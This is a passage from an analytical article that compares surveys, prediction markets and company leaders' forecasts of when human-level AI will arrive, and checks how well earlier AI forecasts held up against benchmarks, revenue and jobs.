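Half the respondents in 2023 estimated the chance that each event would happen within ten years, or by October 2033. That is five months after the deadline for the 2023 claim, so their raw answers are the closest thing to a direct survey of researchers about that deadline.

| Event by October 2033 | Median answer | Mean answer | Middle 70% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
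| HLMI | 10% | 18.3% | 0% to 50% |
| Full automation of labour | 0% | 6.0% | 0% to 10% |

The means are higher because a minority gave very high probabilities. If five people answer 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 65%, their median is 10% and their mean is 20%. Both are valid summaries. The median is the middle answer, while the mean gives the 65% answer the same weight as every other.

The other half of the sample estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. For HLMI, their median answers were five, 20 and 50 years. A straight line between the first two points gives a 23% chance after ten years, more than double the 10% that people gave when asked directly about ten years.

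AI Impacts combines both halves by averaging the curves it fits to everyone's answers. On the combined curve, the probability of HLMI reaches 20% in 2031 and 50% in 2047. A straight line between those points gives about 24% in 2033. If the 2024 respondents' waiting times all shrank in the same proportion as their wait for the 50% date, their figure for May 2033 would be about 26%.

Adamczewski tested how much these calculations affect the result. The curve that AI Impacts uses, a gamma distribution, has only two adjustable numbers, so it often can't match all three of a person's answers. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. But when Adamczewski used curves that matched every answer exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed.

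Using medians instead of means makes a much larger difference. It lowers the probabilities for early years, including 2033, and raises them for distant ones. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very low confidence that it is an improvement. He also considered taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to very small probabilities. For 0.1% and 10%, this gives about 1%, while the ordinary mean is about 5%. He couldn't use it here because so many respondents' curves come too close to 0% or 100%.

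These choices can move the HLMI estimate for 2033 from 10% to about 24% without anyone changing their mind. The disagreement among researchers may be more important. On the pooled question, a quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%.

### The expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel questions the same people repeatedly, so changes in its forecasts can't come from a change in who was invited. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in 2025 with more than 300 experts, including 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. The panel also had 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

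The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the panel about AGI from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert's forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the experts' overall even-odds date is about 2057.

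Nobody asked the panel about 2033, so the following figures are rough estimates. If the 25% is spread evenly over the 13 years from spring 2026 to spring 2039, the seven years before May 2033 give a conditional chance of 25% × 7/13 = 13.5%. Multiplying by 0.8 gives an overall chance of 11%. An even spread probably puts too much of the chance in the first few years. If the logarithm of the waiting time instead follows a bell curve that fits all three dates, the conditional chance by 2033 is about 7% and the overall chance is about 6%.

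So the panel's answers imply a roughly 6% to 11% chance of AGI by the deadline. This range is better read as a minimum for the skill part of the 2023 claim, because the panel's definition of AGI requires much more than skill in "most domains".

The panel's numbers are easy to misread. In an earlier question, from 2025, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would eventually choose each as the closest match to reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

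The blogger titotal and other readers objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. An expert might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect a fifth of panelists to call it rapid because the case will be close. She should answer 20%, even though she sees no chance that the rapid scenario will win the vote. The objection was right, and in November 2025 the institute reworded its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The AGI question avoids the problem because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree.

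### Economists on rapid progress

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues put similar scenarios to a different sample for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). They contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 AI policy specialists took part. They also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey.

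In the rapid scenario, by the end of 2030 AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. It can outperform every freelance software engineer and paralegal, and robots can help in any home or factory. That would satisfy the skill part of the 2023 claim more than two years early. Economists gave the scenario an average probability of 14.0%, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%.

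These figures for 2030 are higher than the panel's implied chance of AGI by 2033, even though the rapid scenario includes physical work. This is partly because 14.0% is a mean and the panel's figures are medians. Respondents also had to divide 100% among only three scenarios, based on how likely each was to be the closest match to what happens, so the rapid scenario could be the closest match without coming true in every detail.

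The median economist in the survey expected American GDP to grow 2.5% a year from 2025 to 2029, or 3.3% if AI progress is rapid. The second figure is surprisingly low for a world in which machines can do most jobs. Economists who expected little change cited slow adoption, infrastructure bottlenecks, an ageing population and the record of earlier technologies.

Even that cautious figure would probably be enough to meet the output part of the claim. The American economy produces about $30 trillion a year, so an extra 0.8 percentage points of growth would add about $240 billion in the first year alone. AI would not account for all of that gain, but about 60% of it would match the $148 billion Walmart had left after paying for its goods.

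Karger and colleagues also found that disagreement about the long-run economy came more from different views of the economic effects of very capable AI than from different views of the pace of AI progress. Two economists who agree about what AI will be able to do in 2033 may therefore still disagree about how much work it will be doing.

### Public forecasts and smaller polls

Forecasters on Metaculus predict much earlier dates. In late July 2026, about 1,900 of them expected the first general AI system in October 2032, and about 1,800 expected the easier "weakly general" system in August 2028. The first date is seven months before the May 2033 deadline, so it implies a slightly more than 50% chance that a general AI system will arrive by then. But both questions depend on a few tests, so they match the skill part of the claim only loosely.

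Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, uses a definition closer to OpenAI's words. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he gives a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. These figures imply a chance of about 45% by May 2033. He expects a further delay before AI actually does even half of those jobs, and gives a 25% chance that the delay will be shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it will be shorter than ten.

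The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra. The poll defined AGI as AI that can match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks it was not trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. In total, 66% thought AGI already existed or would exist by October 2031.

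The 66% is a share of respondents, not a probability, and a sample of 103 has a margin of error of about nine points. Only 5.9% thought superintelligence already existed, many fewer than thought AGI did. The poll defined superintelligence as far surpassing the best human experts in many fields. The skill level in the 2023 claim lies somewhere between AGI and superintelligence. More than half (52.4%) also thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, so at least some of them must expect that breakthrough within five years or think it has already happened.

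### Company leaders

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, which means by about April 2030. Their individual statements differ in what they promise:

- **Dario Amodei of Anthropic** said in January 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be broadly better than almost all people at almost everything.
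- **Sam Altman of OpenAI** said the same month that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.
- **Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind** said in August 2025 that a system with all of people's cognitive abilities might be five to ten years away, possibly nearer five. That means 2030 to 2035.
- **Elon Musk of xAI** wrote in December 2024 that AI would increasingly likely surpass any single person by the end of 2025. He put the chance that it would exceed all of humanity combined by 2030 at about 100%.

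All four run companies that benefit when people believe AGI is close. That belief helps them recruit staff and raise money from investors, who have to pay for chips and data centres years before the revenue arrives. Hassabis, whose laboratory can rely on Google's other income, gave later dates than Amodei and Altman. This is consistent with the idea that the need for money encourages early forecasts, but a comparison of three people can't establish it.

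Sincere belief could produce the same pattern. Someone who expected AGI in 2060 would be less likely to start a company to build it. Anthropic's commitments of about $900 billion would also be reckless if its leaders privately expected slow progress. Company leaders' interests are a reason to give their forecasts less weight, but not to assume the forecasts are false.

### The forecasts compared

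The table converts each forecast into a chance by May 2033 where possible. It omits AI Futures' dates for automated coding because they concern a single occupation.

| Who, and when they answered | Event | Even-odds date | Chance by May 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | HLMI | 2047 | About 24%, from the combined curve |
| Those asked directly about ten years (Adamczewski) | HLMI | Not asked | Median 10%, mean 18% (by October 2033) |
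| Those asked directly about ten years (Adamczewski) | Full automation of labour | Not asked | Median 0%, mean 6% (by October 2033) |
| AI researchers, December 2024 (Portfolio) | HLMI | 2042 | About 26%, if the curve kept its shape |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most panelists agree AGI exists | About 2057 | About 6% to 11% |
| Economists, October 2025–February 2026 (Karger and colleagues) | Rapid scenario | Not asked | Mean 14%, by the end of 2030 |
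| Metaculus users, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | Slightly over 50% |
| Scott Alexander (Astral Codex Ten) | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | About 45% |
| Researchers, October 2026 (Playtech) | AI matches a well-trained person | Not asked | 66% of respondents expect it by October 2031 |
| Hassabis, August 2025 | All human cognitive abilities | 2030 to 2035, with no probability | Not given |
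| Altman, January 2025 | AGI | "Probably" before January 2029 | Over 50% |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Better than almost everyone at almost everything | 2026 or 2027, with no probability | Not given |

### Why the groups differ

Different definitions account for much of the spread in forecasts, as the gap between HLMI and full automation shows. But Amodei and the expert panel also disagree about the speed of progress. Their forecasts are more than 20 years apart, even though Amodei's standard, being better than almost everyone at almost everything, is about as demanding as the panel's definition of AGI.

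Forecasters' professions explain little of their disagreement. In the panel's first three surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute made 408 comparisons between economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists. Only 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and about 5% would do so by chance alone. Karger and colleagues likewise found far more disagreement within each group than between groups.

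However, both samples include few people who build the most advanced models. Only 20 of the panel's industry members worked at five leading AI companies. AI Impacts probably misses many such people too, because it finds respondents through published papers and these companies now publish less. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, did find that those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

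People who choose to work on a subject tend to think it important. In February 2026, 59 people invited to a meeting on existential risk gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI, well before the dates from broader surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of AI researchers may have a milder version of this bias. Forecasts also vary with researchers' backgrounds in ways that are harder to interpret. In three AI Impacts surveys, researchers who earned their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who earned it in North America.

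Company leaders and their staff also know about models that the public hasn't seen. This puts them perhaps several months ahead, as with the three unreleased models in METR's study of Anthropic. That might justify making a forecast a year or two earlier, but hardly moving it from 2050 to 2027, unless what they have seen also makes them expect faster progress later.

The weight people give to recent trends probably matters more. In April 2026, the longest task that AI could finish with 80% reliability was 1.5 hours long on METR's scale. The panel's median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies doubling about every seven months, the older and slower pace. At that pace, it would pass eight hours in autumn 2027, or in early 2027 if it doubled every four months. But the experts' median forecast for eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028.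 Both groups therefore expected progress to slow, or gave the trend little weight more than a year ahead.

Alexander, by contrast, bases the early part of his range on METR's trend and assumes that abilities that are harder to measure are improving about as fast. The panel's experts allow 20 years between AI reliably completing eight-hour software tasks and AGI. In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected AI to automate coding by 2030 and then help develop the other abilities AGI requires. Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted AI in 2025 about equally well, so a forecaster's record over one year is little help in choosing between these views.

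## How earlier forecasts turned out

People have been predicting the progress of AI since the 1950s, and many of their deadlines have passed. Early forecasters mostly expected progress to come sooner than it did. Since 2021, people forecasting AI systems' test scores have more often underestimated them.

### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast requires a date, a measure, and a probability or range, as in "There is a 70% chance that an AI system will outscore the median lawyer on this exam by the end of 2027." A claim such as "AI will soon transform the law" lacks all three.

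The usual measure for forecasts of events that either happen or don't is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Suppose a forecaster gave 90% to an event that happened, and 60% and 20% to two that didn't. Her squared errors are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.04, so her score is 0.41 / 3 = 0.14, better than the 0.25 she would get by always answering 50%.

For quantities such as revenue, a forecaster gives a range. An 80% interval should contain the result about 80% of the time, and the share of intervals that do is called coverage. If only five of a forecaster's ten intervals contain the result, they were probably too narrow, because well-judged intervals would do that badly only 3% of the time. This calculation assumes the ten questions are unrelated. If one surprise, such as the arrival of reasoning models, raised several scores at once, the five misses may reflect a single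 mistake. A forecaster can also get good coverage with uselessly wide ranges, such as 0 to 100 for a percentage score.

Many published forecasting records don't include probabilities. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, graded 69 of its own year-ahead forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Few commentators check themselves so openly, but without probabilities the 48% hit rate is hard to interpret, because it would be excellent if the predicted events had seemed unlikely and terrible if they had seemed nearly certain.

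### From Herbert Simon to Geoffrey Hinton

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that a person can do. More than 40 years after his deadline, they still can't. In 1958 he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 29 years late. Simon's programs could already prove theorems in logic, and he expected other kinds of work to follow quickly. People who expect success in mathematics to carry over to law or management are reasoning in a similar way.

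In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 past predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. This fits the old joke that AI is always 20 years away. A date in that range is close enough to be exciting, but far enough away that the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check it.

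AI Impacts later reanalysed the data and found that some groups did differ, with people working specifically on AGI giving much earlier dates than other AI researchers. Another weakness is that the sample consists of statements somebody thought worth recording, and bold dates attract more attention than cautious ones. Also, by 2012 only forecasts of early dates could have failed. A 1990 prediction for 2060 might be just as wrong, but nobody knows yet. The study is a good reason to distrust a date given without an argument, as OpenAI's ten years was, but it can't show whether the date is too early.

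Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, made a narrower forecast in 2016. He said people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard of prominent predictions, marks his forecast as missed. By 2021 AI had matched radiologists in some studies of single tasks, such as finding breast cancer on mammograms, but it had not taken over the job. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology.

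Hinton later said he had meant only reading images and had got the timing wrong. His advice about training wouldn't have followed even if he had been right about the images. One study at three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting scans. They also supervise examinations, advise other doctors and teach. Faster reading can make scans cheaper too, so doctors order more of them.

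### Forecasts of test scores

Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, ran one of the first careful tests of how well people forecast AI progress. In August 2021 he paid people on the forecasting site Hypermind to predict AI scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of competition math problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

The best score on MATH was then 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt thought the 2025 figure was surprisingly high, but a Google model scored 50.3% in June 2022, three years ahead of the forecast. On MMLU, they expected 57% in the first year, and the best model scored 68%. The forecasters had considered both results very unlikely. But progress was slower than they expected on a test of how well image recognition withstands deliberate tampering.

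Hypermind's software may partly explain the misses. In the discussion of *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt's review of the results, one participant said the site limited how wide a range he could enter. He thought there was a 40% chance that his MMLU range would have contained the result without that limit, but he was 90% sure that he would still have missed on MATH.

Experts did better the following year. Steinhardt concluded in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that they had predicted the 2023 scores fairly well, though he had earlier suspected that they were underestimating progress even more than other forecasters were.

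Those experts came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
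|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question alone, the superforecasters' Brier score would be 0.95 and the experts' 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general. Both expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and both overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by a factor of at least 30.

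The errors on the four AI questions probably share a cause, so they are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent errors would be. Anyone who failed to foresee how much language models would improve was likely to get all four wrong. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant was less accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

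The most accurate forecasts came from a survey in which 421 people made predictions about 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the actual outcomes. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
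| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were far too low only on Cybench. Some forecasters had ignored the existing trend there, and others thought companies would hesitate to publish high hacking scores. The forecasters also had some luck with the timing. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced its o3 model during that time. The model scored 24% on FrontierMath, so people who answered late already knew about more than half of the rise from 2% to 40%.

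The same people were less accurate about risk. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for biological and similar weapons. All three ratings went up. Their Brier score on the three questions was 0.26, slightly worse than they would have scored by answering 50% to each.

Few of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's questions have resolved so far, but one forecast has already proved too low. In late 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That was about five years early, but a reader pointed out that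 the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had together solved three, so the gain was two problems.

### The milestones in the AI Impacts surveys

Researchers' forecasts for particular tasks have been more accurate than the benchmark forecasts suggest. In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks. Patrick Levermore scored the answers in early 2023 and judged that the researchers had expected nine of the tasks to be possible by then and that ten were. Their Brier score was 0.21. Moving all the dates earlier or later would have worsened the score, so at that point the researchers had no clear bias toward dates that were too early or too late.

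Some of the remaining dates now look too late. In 2016, researchers expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, but GPT-4 could do so in 2023. They also expected AI to drive a truck by 2027. Driverless trucks began carrying freight in Texas in 2025, but only on a few routes, which is less than a human driver can do.

The largest error was in mathematics. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof 21 months later. If mathematicians accept the proof, the median forecast was about 28 years too late.

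The expert panel's forecast on a similar question is harder to fault. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median panelist gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of these problems by 2040. Giving 60% to an event that happens isn't a bad forecast, though the panel presumably didn't expect the result within about a year.

### Grading AI 2027

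*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, contains many dated predictions, and they have graded it twice. They express each result as a percentage of the predicted pace. If a development predicted for 12 months after publication takes 18 months, the result is 67%.

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February, the overall pace was about 65%. The parts varied widely:

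- **Software repair:** The scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
- **Revenue:** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- **Valuation:** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.
- **Time horizons:** The length of software task that AI could finish grew at 1.04 times the pace of the forecasters' central projection, but at only 0.66 times that of the chart they had published, which contained an error.

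The total depends on the averaging method. Averaging all 15 predictions gives 75%, a figure raised by the seven about computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. The project preferred to average by category, which gives 58–66%.

By August the estimate had risen to 70–90%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). Some of that rise may have come from no longer counting the project's older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which were badly wrong. The project also admitted several errors about politics and security. China had not merged its AI projects, the leading companies had weaker security than the scenario described, and polls showed much less public concern about AI than it described.

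The forecasters graded their own work, so the results call for some caution, but they published their predictions and results in a spreadsheet that others can check. Kokotajlo also wrote an essay in 2021 predicting what AI would be like in 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he got almost all of it right, but its author, Scott Alexander, worked with him on *AI 2027* and so isn't a neutral judge. Alexander lists errors in both directions. AI mastered the negotiation game Diplomacy three years earlier than Kokotajlo expected, but the wave of AI propaganda he predicted did not arrive.

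Naam is much harsher, finding that the original scenario overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100. But the scenario predicted performance on the kind of task METR uses, so it can be close to schedule on that measure and still greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work.

### What company leaders said

Several predictions by people at AI companies have now come due.

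| Prediction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, August 2023: AI like a well-educated person in two or three years | August 2025 to August 2026 | Disputed |
| Musk, 2024: AI "probably" smarter than any single human next year | End of 2025 | Mostly false |
| Altman, January 2025: AI agents may join the workforce this year | End of 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | False in the relevant sense |
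| Julian Schrittwieser of Anthropic, 2025: models working alone for a full eight-hour day | Mid-2026 | Met in February 2026, if a 50% success rate is enough |

The verdicts on Musk and on Amodei's remark about code come from *2025 in AI predictions*, in which Jessica Taylor grades statements she collected. Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant or how to count it. Taylor considers the number of lines the wrong measure, presumably because a programmer may still have to dictate and correct the lines that AI writes. Amodei was wrong about September 2025 by any measure that covers the whole software industry.

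Amodei's 2023 statement is harder to judge. In the interview, he was talking about a model that would seem like a generally well-educated person during an hour's conversation, and he added that it might still be unable to do most jobs. Marcus's *There are no heroes in commercial AI* instead describes the statement as a promise of AGI in two to three years and accuses Amodei of quietly moving the deadline. The models of 2026 arguably meet Amodei's description, though not the definitions of AGI that most surveys use.

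These lists exaggerate how often forecasters expect too much, because predictions of little change rarely make news. AI Forecast Ledger chooses the "loudest" predictions, and it counts one hit and four misses among those it has settled. Of the 12 predictions about 2025 that Taylor grades, nine were too ambitious, but she points out that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to be those who expect a lot.

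### Todd's comparison

Todd's October 2026 review, which covers about 18 months, found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that what company leaders promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

The forecasts he made as a member of the expert panel support the first half of that ranking. He expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The actual best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He forecast a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro for the end of 2026, but AI scored 53% a year earlier. Both forecasts were higher than most of the panel's. He also gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027.

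The last example shows how a strict score can mislead. Aidan McLaughlin, whom Taylor lists under his online name, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. He was wrong, and a Brier score would penalise him. But a different OpenAI system apparently solved one nine months after his deadline, so he had a much better idea of what was coming than Todd did.

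Todd counts three of his five formal forecasts as inside his intervals and two as far too slow. Two misses out of five is unremarkable. If he meant them as 80% intervals, he would miss at least two about a quarter of the time. The three successes are provisional, because they concern AI's time horizon and revenue at the end of 2026 and its share of work in 2027. His revenue forecast may turn out too high. He expected leading AI companies to reach $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, whereas the latest run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic add up to $131 billion.

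Todd's choice of questions matters more. His clearest examples are mathematics and programming, where AI has improved fastest and a computer can mark the answers. His list omits robots, medicine and management. It includes the economy, where he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment. His evidence therefore supports only the claim that almost everyone underestimated AI's sales and its performance on checkable tasks, which is narrower than the claim in his title.

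His errors also came largely from one source. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he placed many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, and everyone who had hedged this way predicted too little progress on many questions at once. This result comes from a single period, and if progress had returned to its earlier pace, the same forecasts would have predicted too much.

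Todd's rule that "six months" from a company leader means six to 18 months is generous, because it treats a forecast that takes three times as long as predicted as only a little too optimistic. By that standard, Hinton's forecast about radiologists could come true as late as 2031 and still count as only a little too optimistic.

### Benchmarks, revenue and jobs

Forecasters' errors have varied by topic. On benchmarks, most groups have predicted scores that were too low. Todd explains that he had not appreciated how a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. When a model's capability rises steadily, its odds of solving a problem tend to grow by a constant factor. If those odds double at each step, a score that starts at 2% goes to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57% and 72%. Someone who saw the first step and added two points each time would expect 16% at the end.

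The same arithmetic explains some forecasts that were too high. Once a score passes about 80%, each further doubling of the odds adds few points, and faulty questions can stop the score from rising. Scores on SWE-bench Verified had already reached 72% when many people forecast 85% or more.

Outsiders have underestimated revenue even more than test scores. The 421 people surveyed about 2025 were unusually optimistic about AI, yet they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined revenue of only $16 billion a year. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave them an outdated starting value of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but many expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct value would have given only $19 billion. Superforecasters on the expert panel later expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026,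 and Todd reports that they had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* put its leading company's revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

AI companies can be too optimistic. In October, AI Forecast Ledger relayed a report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below its earlier projections.

On jobs and growth, the cautious forecasts have held up best. An online commentator whom Taylor quotes predicted in 2025 that an improved version of the agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months, which did not happen. Workers have adopted AI slightly faster than expected. Most of the panel thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual share at 5.7%. But this has not yet led to the changes in employment that bold forecasters predicted. The public also worries less about technology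 than people in the field assumed. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

The errors in forecasting benchmarks are a reason to move estimates for the skill part of the 2023 claim somewhat earlier, at least for work that can be checked, and the errors on revenue are a reason to do the same for the output part. The slow effect on jobs is much weaker evidence against the output part, because AI could match one large corporation's output without visibly changing national employment.

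### From one year to ten

The tournament's organisers hoped to learn whether accuracy over a year or two carries over to longer forecasts, so they compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants did not tend towards high or low estimates of the risk.

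This evidence is weaker than it looks. Accuracy on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, especially when many of them concern unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, and that noise makes a real link harder to find. The long-run questions were also about disasters, including nuclear war and pandemics, so they are only loosely related to whether AI will match experts by 2033. Still, nobody has found a link that would let us pick the right ten-year forecast from a one-year record. Epoch AI's check of the 2025 survey similarly found that people who gave early dates for HLMI did about as well as those who gave late ones.

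The best-documented forecasting skill covers short periods. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. This is a large advantage, but 300 days is about an eighth of the time left before May 2033. The article also reports a July 2026 analysis suggesting that AI systems had caught up with superforecasters on a changing set of questions, but those systems have no ten-year record either.

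Small errors in a growth rate also lead to large errors in a forecast over time. Suppose one forecaster thinks AI's time horizon doubles every seven months and another thinks it doubles every four. After a year, their forecasts differ by a factor of 2.4, which they could easily attribute to measurement noise. After six and a half years, they differ by a factor of more than 300. A forecaster who is right about the current rate can still be wrong about 2033 if growth in computing power slows around 2030, and no result from 2026 tests that part of her forecast.

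The AI Impacts date for HLMI has moved earlier in every survey since the first. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its expert panel also raised its expectations of AI's impact between mid-2025 and spring 2026. If forecasters made full use of what they knew, their dates would move later about as often as earlier. When a forecast keeps moving in one direction, the next revision will probably go the same way, so the surveys' dates may still be too late. But four surveys are a short series, and the AI Futures Project's dates moved later in 2025 before they moved earlier in 2026.

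The tournament's next questions come due in 2030 and will test forecasts made eight years ahead. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%, so both groups will have been badly wrong if he does. Even if he doesn't, more than two years will remain before the deadline for the 2023 claim.
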